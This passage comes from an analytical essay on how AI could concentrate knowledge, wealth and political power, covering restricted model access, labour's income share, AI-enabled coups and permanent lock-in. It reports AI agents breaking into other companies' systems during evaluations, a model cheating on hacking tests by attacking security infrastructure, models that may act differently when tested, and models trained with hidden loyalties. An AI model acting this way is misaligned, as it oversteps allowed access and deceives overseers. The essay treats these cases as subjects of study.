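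Horvitz and West are also concerned that AI can use people's online behaviour to work out their fears, insecurities and need for recognition. This is a different kind of gap, in which whoever runs such a system could know a great deal about users who know very little about the system. The editorial connects these trends to threats to personal autonomy, democratic decisions and trust in institutions.

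OpenAI's own tests point to both an informed elite and systems that nobody fully understands. After its agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left them a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Only OpenAI could run this experiment before Astra's release, so its staff knew things the public didn't. But they had to run it because they couldn't predict the behaviour from the model's design.

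Horvitz and West's fear is closest to the scenario in Kaczynski's passage where the systems become too complex for anyone to run. That could also happen under an elite, because its members can benefit from a machine they don't understand as long as it works as intended.

One reply is that people have always used things they couldn't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, because they knew from experience what it did. Careful testing might likewise show what an AI model does. This is a fair point about any one model, but developers replace their models every few months, whereas aspirin changed little between 1900 and 1970. A capable AI model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

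Insiders could also lose their advantage in understanding. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, a 2024 article in *Nature*, warns that scientists who rely on AI may overestimate how much they understand, and so produce more research while understanding less. AI companies now use AI in their own research, so their staff might know how to produce a better model without being able to explain what made it better.

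### Who holds the discoveries

A company that runs an unreleased model on open problems sees the answers first and decides whether to publish, patent or withhold them. For example, while testing an unreleased model, OpenAI found a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, which it shared in May 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. In October, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts from a model that the public still couldn't use. It warned that manuscripts without computer-checked proofs could contain errors.

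Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, have announced mathematical advances, and that some of the industry's results have come from unreleased models.

Mathematicians working on the same problems could not know that an answer existed until it was published. A doctoral student could have spent her summer on a question whose answer was already on a company's server. Outsiders also see only what the company shows them. OpenAI described its ten results in August as a selection, and they could not tell what it had left out.

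However, OpenAI did publish many mathematical results. I don't think we can infer much about other fields from this, because companies have little reason to keep mathematics secret. Theorems are hard to sell, and publishing them brings prestige.

Security flaws are a better test, since criminals and governments will pay for them. CNA reports that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. OpenAI told the maintainers about 304 critical findings and proposed patches. That was responsible, but for a while one company had hundreds of new ways to attack other people's computers, and everyone else depended on its good conduct.

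A company would be more tempted to keep a discovery secret if it were a new drug, a battery material or a trading strategy, where profit depends on excluding competitors. There is no public evidence that an AI company is withholding a major discovery of this kind, though there wouldn't be any if the secret were well kept.

Secrets of this sort tend not to last. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a form of encryption that lets strangers exchange messages securely. The agency kept it secret until 1997, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the same method public in 1977, only four years after Cocks invented it. Rivals whose models are only months behind could often repeat a discovery within a year if it requires only computing. A discovery that depends on a company's private data or on years of clinical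 trials would be much harder for them to repeat, and a patent could protect it even after it became public.

### The dilemma of access

Giving more people access to a powerful model also gives more people the means to do harm with it. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can adapt open-weight models to their needs and collaborate on them more easily, but can also remove the guardrails. Restricting a model avoids this, but it leaves a few people with the capability and the choice of who deserves it. Joy's essay deals with the same conflict.

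Restricting access to a new model can give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Suppose a model can find a flaw in the software that hospitals use. Attackers need one week to exploit it, and the supplier needs six weeks to repair every hospital's copy. If both get the model on the same day, hospitals are exposed for five weeks. If the supplier gets it two months early, they are not exposed at all. But a supplier that isn't on the list of trusted partners gets no head start, so its hospitals are still exposed for five weeks when an open-weight equivalent appears.

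Some defenders say they are in that position now. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that security researchers complain about limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defenders. They say the limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

Open-weight models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt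 that fast.

Papadatos seems to me to have the stronger argument, at least for slow-moving organisations. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. So attackers can learn where to look even from the fixes that a restricted programme produces, and the head start helps only people who install those fixes in time.

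The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that open models are much cheaper to run, which matters to both defenders and criminals with little money. For software, restriction mostly delays wider access to these capabilities, by four to seven months on current estimates. The delay can be worthwhile if defenders use it, and it is easier to justify if the restriction has an end date and people outside the trusted group receive the repairs. OpenAI says it is spending a significant amount of its computing power on fixing open-source software for free, which goes some way towards sharing the repairs.

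Biology is a harder case than software because the human body can't be patched. A few months' warning may be too short to develop a vaccine, let alone give it to everyone, so there would still be reason to withhold dangerous biological abilities after the software industry has caught up. A lasting restriction would need someone to keep deciding who is trustworthy. The companies making that decision would also be selling the technology, and a government making it would be the other kind of gatekeeper that Lewis described. Either way, the restriction would fail if an open-weight developer released a model with the same ability, and the White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open-source ones so far.

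## Could AI concentrate income and wealth?

A person can have free use of an excellent AI model and own no part of the companies that profit from it. If she lives on her wages and machines take over her work, access to the model won't replace her lost income. How she fares depends on how much of the economy's income goes to workers, how much goes to the owners of machines, and how many owners there are.

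### How easily machines replace workers

Economists divide income between labour (wages and benefits) and capital (the profits, interest and rent that go to the owners of companies, machines and buildings). Adding machines can raise or lower labour's share. A carpenter gets little from a third hammer, so extra hammers soon lose their value while the carpenter's work becomes more valuable, which can raise labour's share. Robots that need no operator can stay useful however many there are, so adding them can lower it.

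The *elasticity of substitution* measures this difference. It is the percentage by which firms increase the capital they use per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital. In the standard model it determines how the two shares change:

labour's share / capital's share = c × (L/K)^ρ

Here L is the amount of labour, K is the amount of capital, c is a constant that depends on the technology, and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). More capital per worker lowers labour's share if the elasticity is above 1 (ρ is positive) and raises it if the elasticity is below 1 (ρ is negative).

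Suppose labour starts with 60% of income, so the ratio of labour's share to capital's is 1.5, and capital per worker then rises eightfold. With an elasticity of 1.5, ρ is 1/3, so the ratio halves to 0.75 and labour's share falls to about 43%. With an elasticity of 0.75, ρ is −1/3, so the ratio doubles to 3 and labour's share rises to 75%. The same model also gives the change in wages and in the total income of capital owners.

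| Elasticity | Labour's share | Wages | Capital owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 75% | 2.4 times as high | 1.2 times as high |
| 1 | 60% | 2.3 times as high | 2.3 times as high |
| 1.5 | 43% | 2.0 times as high | 3.9 times as high |

Wages at least roughly double in every row, so a falling labour share doesn't have to make workers poorer. But with the higher elasticity, most of the gain goes to owners.

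### Who owns the machines

In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that he was probably wrong about the past but right about the future. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. So when the rich saved more, returns fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. Trammell and Patel expect that limit to disappear once AI and robots can do all the work people now do. Capital's share of income would then approach 100%, and people's incomes would depend on what they owned.

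Wealth is distributed far less equally than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

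But people don't hold the same mix of assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes little to an economy run by robots. The richest 1% hold 54% of the listed company shares that American households own, and the poorer half hold 1%. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are not listed, so only founders, employees and large investors can easily buy into them. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

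Small differences in returns add up over a century. Suppose a family owns 1% of a country's wealth and its fortune grows by 6% a year, while total wealth grows by 4%. After 100 years the family owns about 6.7%. In the past, heirs often spent or divided such fortunes, and people who started with nothing could build new ones by working or founding companies. If machines did the work and ran the companies, new fortunes would be rarer, and a family that spent its fortune could hardly earn it back. Trusts that restrict heirs' spending could preserve old fortunes.

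Poor countries could lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. They have grown by bringing in machines and methods that make their plentiful labour more productive. Trammell and Patel, crediting the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, write that this route closes once machines can easily replace workers. A country's income per person would then depend mostly on how much capital it already had.

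Market power could also concentrate income, even if machines never replaced most workers. A company with few rivals can charge more than its costs, and the extra goes to its owners. Training a large AI model costs the same however many people use it. If that cost is a billion dollars, it comes to $10 per customer for a company with 100 million customers, but $100 for a rival with 10 million. The chip industry is even more concentrated, since one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A few cloud computing companies own most of the world's AI chips, but they could still compete on price.

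The companies selling AI models may not keep high profits while open-weight models trail theirs by only a few months. Trammell and Patel note that the railways' builders and owners captured little of the growth that railways made possible. Most of it went to people who bought and sold goods that had become cheaper to transport. The big winners from AI could likewise be landowners, power companies or firms that nobody yet associates with AI.

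### Does labour's share have to vanish?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share but doubts that it will reach 100%. He points out that investors keep adding machines only while the returns cover the machines' loss of value and the reward savers want for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, a new machine has to earn 33% a year. Capital can grow without limit only if new machines keep earning that much, however many already exist. If their return falls below that, accumulation stops, and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

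This is a good reason to doubt the extreme outcome, but a labour share of 20% or 30% would still be about half of today's or less. Albrecht may also overstate how hard the extreme outcome is to reach. AI chips lose value quickly, largely because newer chips do more work for the same money. The same savings therefore buy more machine work each year, so the amount of useful capital could keep growing even as individual chips became worthless.

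In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions but thinks those assumptions describe an implausible world. In that world, machines surpass people at everything, yet people still own the machines, make sound decisions about them and can rely on courts to protect their property. He quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who expects that such abundance would considerably change ideas about property. These objections suggest that anyone counting on shares bought today to provide for distant descendants is relying on institutions that might not last, but they don't make a fair distribution more likely.

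### What a replaceable worker would earn

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) explains why wages might not fall to nothing even if machines could do every job. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, assumes that computers can do all valuable work but that computing power is limited. He separates *bottleneck* work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't. Energy production might be bottleneck work, and live performance might be supplementary. As computing power grows, machines take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them.

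A worker then earns the value of the computing power she saves. Suppose it takes 1,000 units of computing power to do an accountant's work for a year, and each unit could produce $60 of output elsewhere. Employing the accountant frees those units, so a firm will pay her up to $60,000. If the economy's computing power grows a hundredfold, total output grows about as much, but she still earns $60,000. Someone doing supplementary work earns less than the cost of replacing her, because otherwise a firm would save money by automating her job.

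Workers' total pay therefore stops growing while the owners of computing power earn more and more, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. In an extension of the model, machines also do scientific research, which makes each unit of computing power more productive. That version's output formula implies that the accountant's pay would keep rising, but more slowly than the economy grows.

Restrepo also shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before. If they didn't, they could set up an economy without AI and earn their old wages there. Individual workers could still lose much of their income, especially if computing power is plentiful and automation arrives in sudden breakthroughs. A translator's pay, for example, might drop overnight. If computing power is scarce, automation is more gradual, and total wages rise steadily during the transition.

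The argument assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. An economy without AI would also need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid it for both. American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses were as strong as ever, but they couldn't move to a place without tractors, and farmers had better uses for the land that grew their feed. Restrepo acknowledges this problem but replies that the total of wages and income from resources such as land would still rise. Many workers own no land, however, so a rise in that total might not help them.

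People may also prefer other people to provide some services. A Beethoven quartet takes four musicians as long to play as it did two centuries ago, yet musicians' pay has risen because they could otherwise leave for better-paid jobs. Economists call this the Baumol effect. If AI made most goods very cheap, people might spend a growing part of their income on care, teaching and performance by humans, and labour's share of income could rise.

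Restrepo doubts that the preference would survive a large enough difference in quality, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor. It would probably survive where people are paying for the human involvement itself. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but people still watch humans play. However, only a few players make a good living from chess, so human services could keep their value without supporting everyone who now has a job.

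Competition could pass many of the gains to consumers too. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, with most of the rest reaching consumers through lower prices. Lower prices help anyone with an income but, as Zvi points out, they aren't enough for someone who has neither wages nor capital.

### What the figures show so far

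American workers' share of business output was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the figures began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It was 65% in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). Hourly pay still grew by 1.0% over the year after inflation, but output per hour grew by 2.1%.

Most of the fall in the labour share happened before AI could have caused it. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) puts the share at 63.9% in early 2000. The index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis data page, implies a share of about 56.5% in 2017. So about two-thirds of the decline since 2000 came at least five years before ChatGPT. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to forces such as weaker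 unions and the movement of factories abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause.

Profits show a similar pattern. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) quotes Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, who found that returns on capital outside finance were high by historical standards and had risen around the time of the pandemic, also before ChatGPT. One would expect high returns during a period of heavy investment if machines replaced workers easily, but market power could also produce them.

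The latest changes in labour's share are small enough for revisions to matter. The first estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was just under 53%, but the revised index implies about 53.4%, a correction larger than the fall from the second quarter to the third. The measure also counts output before subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. If companies buy more chips that become obsolete within a few years, labour's share can fall even though some of the money only replaces old chips and doesn't make owners richer.

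Even if we were certain that labour's share had fallen, we couldn't infer the elasticity from that, because the constant c in the formula can also change. A company that moves its factory abroad or automates a particular task can lower labour's share even if capital and labour are no easier to substitute than before.

Employment figures are closer to a direct measure of AI's effects. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that AI had not caused widespread displacement, but that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their original 2025 study used records from a large US payroll company and compared jobs within the same firms, so a firm's general difficulties can't explain the gap. But the gap could have other causes. Interest rates rose steeply from 2022, and technology companies that had hired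 heavily during the pandemic may have stopped recruiting juniors first.

Other studies found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found in 2025 that chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations. Yale's Budget Lab reported the same year that the mix of American jobs was changing only slightly faster than during earlier waves of computing, and that this change had begun before ChatGPT. Both studies are about a year old, and AI agents have improved a lot since. A fall in entry-level jobs would also not prove that income was moving to capital, because some of it might be going to experienced workers.

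A few years of data are weak evidence about what will happen over a century. According to the economic historian Robert Allen, output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Someone who extended the trend in 1840 would have expected wages to keep falling behind output. The later recovery is not a reliable guide to AI either, because Victorian factories still needed workers.

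### Taxes and shared ownership

Korinek and Stiglitz argued in a 2017 working paper that if AI makes a country richer, the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still be better off. They said AI increases inequality both by letting innovators earn more than their innovations cost and by changing what workers and the owners of other resources earn. Some of the resulting gains are windfalls that a government can tax without discouraging anything useful. For example, if robots make land more valuable, the government can tax land without reducing the amount of it. They thought such taxes could, under plausible conditions, compensate workers even if machines came to dominate human labour.

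Trammell and Patel don't think taxes on land and natural resources would be enough, because natural resources account for only about 5% of global income. They argue for high capital taxes that rise with a person's wealth, and especially for taxes on large inheritances. People would have spent about half of what they leave to their heirs had they lived longer, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing people while they are alive.

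Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying for a tax on capital. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax and the government takes half of the return, investments must earn 8% before tax, and people stop making those that earn less. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so they produce less and their wages fall. In Albrecht's textbook model, workers lose slightly in the long run even if they receive all the revenue, because the economy is smaller. Capital shrinks more when workers are easier to replace.

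This objection is serious while most people live on wages, but it depends on savers refusing to accept less than a fixed return. A tax on profits from market power need not have the same effect, because investors would still fund a company that earns far more than they require. The objection also weakens as wages become a smaller part of income, because there is less wage income for the tax to reduce. Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would slow growth, but they think limiting inequality justifies this.

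They worry more about owners moving their capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its taxes. If she earns 5% a year and invests all her returns in the other country, it takes a little over eight years before she has twice as much there. If she earns 100%, it takes less than a year. Countries would have to agree on a common tax, but each would be tempted to attract investment by undercutting the others.

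Kaushik Basu, a Cornell economist and former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, wants to tax great fortunes mainly because of the power they bring. Writing in the Indian newspaper Mint in 2026, he argued that a few super-rich people might use powerful AI systems to end democracy, a more realistic prospect in his view than AI agents turning on their creators. He proposed a special wealth tax on the super-rich that would leave potential oligarchs with less and give the proceeds to people below a certain income.

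Some economists prefer to tax what people spend. Zvi reports the argument of Tom Holden, who thinks that inequality in consumption is what matters and that taking capital hurts investment. A tax on spending doesn't answer Basu, because a billionaire who lives modestly would pay little and keep control of his companies. Zvi sees nothing wrong with vast fortunes as long as everyone else has plenty and the political system is stable, but he agrees that great wealth can turn into political power. Basu's case is strongest on that point, though he gives no evidence that AI billionaires are likely to try to end democracy.

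His tax would face practical problems too. Private AI companies are hard for outsiders, including tax officials, to value. The rate would also have to rise with returns. A 2% tax on wealth takes two-fifths of a 5% return but only a tenth of a 20% return, so it would do little to slow a fortune growing that fast. If the super-rich already had as much influence as Basu fears, they could probably block the tax, which is a reason to introduce it early.

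Governments could instead give everyone a share of the capital. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. Alaska similarly invests part of its oil revenue in a fund that has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. A national fund could also buy shares in private AI companies that ordinary savers can't invest in. Paying market prices wouldn't reduce the reward for building those companies, but the government would have to find the money, and the shares might already be expensive.

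Preventing poverty could cost little if AI made countries as rich as these scenarios suppose. If total income grew a hundredfold, a 1% tax would raise as much as everyone earns today. But a dividend gives people no say in how companies use their machines, and a government that owned most of the machines would itself have enormous power. Trammell and Patel therefore favour spreading ownership of capital among individuals, even though pooling it might produce higher returns.

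## Could a small group take power with AI and keep it?

Some people fear that a small group could use AI to take over a state and then hold power far longer than past dictators have. These two claims need separate support, because plotters might seize a capital and lose it within a month, while a government that won power lawfully might find a way never to give it up. Wealth alone isn't enough to take power or to keep it, since even a billionaire needs people to carry out his orders.

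### Why rulers have needed other people

*Selectorate theory*, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003, explains how rulers depend on supporters. The *selectorate* is everyone with some say in who rules. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in office. This may be about half of the voters in a democracy, but a few hundred generals, police chiefs and party officials in a dictatorship.

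The size of the coalition affects how a ruler spends money. Suppose he has $1 billion a year to keep his supporters happy. If he needs 1,000 of them, he can give each $1 million. If he needs 10 million, he can give each only $100, so he does better to spend the money on roads and schools they can all use. A small coalition also tends to be loyal if many people could replace its members. If the selectorate has 100,000 members and a rival would pick his own 1,000 supporters from it at random, a coalition member who helps him into power has only a 1% chance of keeping her privileges.

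A ruler therefore gains from needing fewer people, but somebody has to carry the rifles, collect the taxes and keep the electricity on, and those people can refuse. When Wolfgang Kapp's troops occupied Berlin in 1920, civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money and workers went on strike. He gave up within a week. In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that they were ordered to drag lawmakers out and did not do so. The lawmakers voted against the decree within three hours.

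Refusing an order does not always stop it from being carried out. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government jailed him and found other officers who obeyed. One refusal matters little unless others refuse too, and each officer has to guess what the rest will do.

If AI systems and robots could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, a ruler would need the support of only the people who controlled the machines. That group could be a handful of people instead of thousands, and nobody outside it could stop the government by refusing to work. Machines can't yet occupy a city or arrest a minister, so this is a claim about future systems. It also assumes that the machines would follow the ruler's orders. Developers could train them to refuse unlawful orders, which would restore some of the check that soldiers and officials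 provide now, as long as the ruler couldn't retrain the machines.

Controlling the machines might still not be enough to hold power. According to Bryan Caplan (2008), the economist Ludwig von Mises believed that public opinion decides policy in dictatorships as well as democracies, because a leader can only guide people where they already want to go. On that view, a ruler with an obedient robot army would still have to change people's minds. AI persuasion might help him only modestly, since its effects mostly faded in the experiments. But Mises was thinking of rulers who needed their subjects' work, and a ruler who didn't need it could ignore public opinion more safely.

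### Three ways AI could help a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three risk factors in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). The factors can occur together, but each gives a different person an opportunity to take power.

A head of government could insist that the AI systems in the army and civil service obey him personally. Soldiers and officials usually owe their loyalty to a constitution or the law, and many would hesitate to swear loyalty to him instead. An AI system has no such loyalty or reluctance unless someone builds it in. This route is the closest to ordinary politics because he already holds office and commands the forces he needs.

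AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A few insiders at a developer might train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve its customers, and if that model helped to build later ones, it might pass the loyalty on. If governments came to depend on these models over time, the insiders could gain power without holding public office. Nobody has shown that this has happened. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem by training a model to pursue a concealed aim and asking four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. The result is encouraging for inspectors with full access, but customers usually have no more access than the fourth team.

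The third factor is exclusive access to systems that are much better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. When a company restricts a dangerous model to vetted partners, the people who control the model have abilities that outsiders can't match or even see, though this is still far from a coup. If future systems could do the work of thousands of experts, one executive might command the equivalent of a large intelligence agency without having to persuade anyone to join it.

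Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that auditors check for hidden loyalties, and that no single person control the strongest systems. These measures would be much easier to introduce before a government depends on AI, because afterwards the person they are meant to restrain might be able to block them.

Plotters would also run the risk that an AI system with aims of its own would keep the power it seized for them. According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, they would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and could not easily use people to keep those systems under control at the same time. Cautious plotters would take this risk seriously, but any who ignored it would expose everyone else to the danger of an AI takeover as well as a dictatorship.

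### Why past tyrannies ended

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Caplan calls governments like those of Stalin, Hitler and Mao totalitarian because they tried to remake human beings. He argues that most of their brutality went far beyond what they needed to stay in power.

None of these tyrannies stayed at its worst for long. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to relax after Mao. In extracts from the chapter on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or lucky. He argues that a regime survives a succession only if its next leaders still believe in it. But to keep up with freer countries, it has to let those future leaders learn from abroad, and what they see there weakens their belief. Caplan concludes that the main dangers are any technology that solves the problem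 of succession and any movement towards world government, which would leave no freer countries to learn from.

In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, he explains why successors tend to be milder. Revolutions bring bloodthirsty believers to the top, but an established regime attracts cautious careerists, who greatly outnumber the believers after two generations.

North Korea fits this account only partly. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and passed power from father to son twice. The regime keeps out most foreign news, and as Caplan would predict, the country has fallen far behind South Korea. But this has not brought the regime down, because it has nuclear weapons and help from China. A government can apparently survive next to a much richer and freer rival if nobody is willing to attack it.

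Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for another thousand, a figure he repeats on Econlib (2008). He admits the estimate involves guesswork, and it predates modern AI, which bears directly on both dangers he named.

### How a regime could stop changing

In a passage of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, a fictional author lists four ways a ruling group can fall. Outsiders can conquer it, or it can govern so badly that the masses revolt, let a strong and discontented middle group form, or lose the will to rule. He adds that a ruling class able to prevent all four would stay in power permanently.

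Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could make this possible. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Earlier versions of the argument were thin. The blog Cold Takes had used lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history, but its post *Weak point in "most important century"* called the blog's main treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and said the support it had linked to included informal notes by Riedel.

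A dictator's values change as he ages and disappear when he dies, but values stored in a computer file can stay the same for as long as someone keeps several copies and repairs any that differ. Suppose each copy of one digit has a one in 1,000 chance of being corrupted in a year. If the regime keeps three copies and restores the majority version every year, it loses the digit only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about three in a million, and extra copies reduce it further.

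The regime also needs AI systems that understand its stored values and put them into practice. These systems don't age, and a broken one can be replaced with an exact copy, so the regime avoids fights over succession. If a system drifts from those values as it learns, the regime can restart the original and use it to check the newer version. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what the US Constitution means.

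Finally, to last, the regime must be impossible to overthrow. AI soldiers and police that share its aims will not mutiny, and if it dominates the world, no foreign army can defeat it. Finnveden and colleagues concluded that institutions of this kind could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years. Their conclusion is about what would be technically possible, and it depends on developers learning to give an AI system exact and lasting aims, which they can't yet do reliably.

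MacAskill's broader idea is *persistent path-dependence*. An event has this effect if it could easily have gone differently and its results last for a good part of civilisation's lifetime and predictably make the future better or worse. Society can keep changing in the meantime. For example, if one of two countries came to dominate the world, its government might change many times, but the future could still be very different from the one the other country would have produced.

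MacAskill describes several ways to keep power besides AI institutions. Rulers might no longer die, and if Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. People might also be able to make their own beliefs immune to evidence, or choose the beliefs of the next generation, most of whom MacAskill expects to be AI. A dictator whose subjects were designed to approve of him would not need secret police. This resembles Lewis's fear of a generation that decides what its descendants will value, but MacAskill is more specific about how it might do so.

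One objection is that every past society has changed, so there is no reason to expect a regime to last now. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. The comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but a roulette ball settles because friction slows it down, and MacAskill has to show that the causes of social change would disappear too. Ending death would remove one cause, and running out of new technologies to discover would remove another, though nobody knows whether or when either will happen. He estimates, by judgment rather than calculation, that the expected variation in how good the future could be will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control.

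### How yearly risk adds up

A regime can last a long time without being invulnerable. If its chance of falling is p each year, it survives n years with probability (1 − p)^n.

| Yearly chance of falling | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | Almost never |
| 1% | 37% | Almost never |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has an even chance of falling within about 34 years. If AI cut that yearly risk to 0.1%, the regime would probably outlive everyone alive when it took power. But if the risk stayed at 0.1%, the regime would almost certainly not survive a million years. The longest forecasts therefore hold only if the risk keeps falling towards zero.

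MacAskill thinks a small group might be able to do this. A government that is secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If a regime's yearly risk of losing power starts at 2% and halves every 20 years, it has a 46% chance of lasting a century and a 45% chance of lasting forever. The two figures are close because nearly all the risk comes in the first century. If this is right, the best time to prevent a permanent dictatorship is early on, while it still looks temporary.

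The result is very different if unforeseeable accidents keep the yearly risk of the regime falling at 0.05% or more. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is then below 1%. This makes little difference to people alive today, since a regime with a 0.05% yearly risk has about a 95% chance of lasting 100 years.

### What could break the chain

For its rule to last, a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. A version of the profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Stable totalitarianism*, says that this path involves "multiple unlikely steps" and ranks the problem somewhat below the organisation's highest priorities.

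Suppose taking and keeping power requires four steps: taking one state, becoming safe from the others, surviving revolts and splits, and preventing the regime's values from changing. If each step has a 30% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing all four is about 0.8%. At 70% per step, it is 24%. But the later steps might be much easier for a group that had managed the first, because AI good enough to replace an army would also give it a large advantage in suppressing a revolt. In that case, multiplying four pessimistic guesses made separately would give far too low a number.

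Rival states and firms are the most visible obstacle. Open-weight models are only months behind and computing power is split among many owners, so one company would find it very hard to get far enough ahead to dominate the world. MacAskill answers that if AI sped up AI research enough, even a small lead could soon become decisive. That is uncertain, because chips and power stations take time to build even if their designers are very capable.

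Rivals offer less protection against a coup at home. If a president took over his own country with the army's AI systems, an equally good model in a laboratory abroad could not remove him. Rivals also don't guarantee change. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, each ruler could keep what he had for as long as that advantage lasted. Earlier defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, did not last. Having several rulers would also allow the foreign influence that Caplan thinks weakens belief, unless they all governed in the same way.

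Dictators also make mistakes because people are afraid to bring them bad news. In 1982 Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands, expecting that Britain would not fight back. They lost the war and gave up power the following year. But a ruler can survive a terrible error. During Mao's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated the harvest, the state took grain that the villages needed, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Mao still led the party until he died in 1976.

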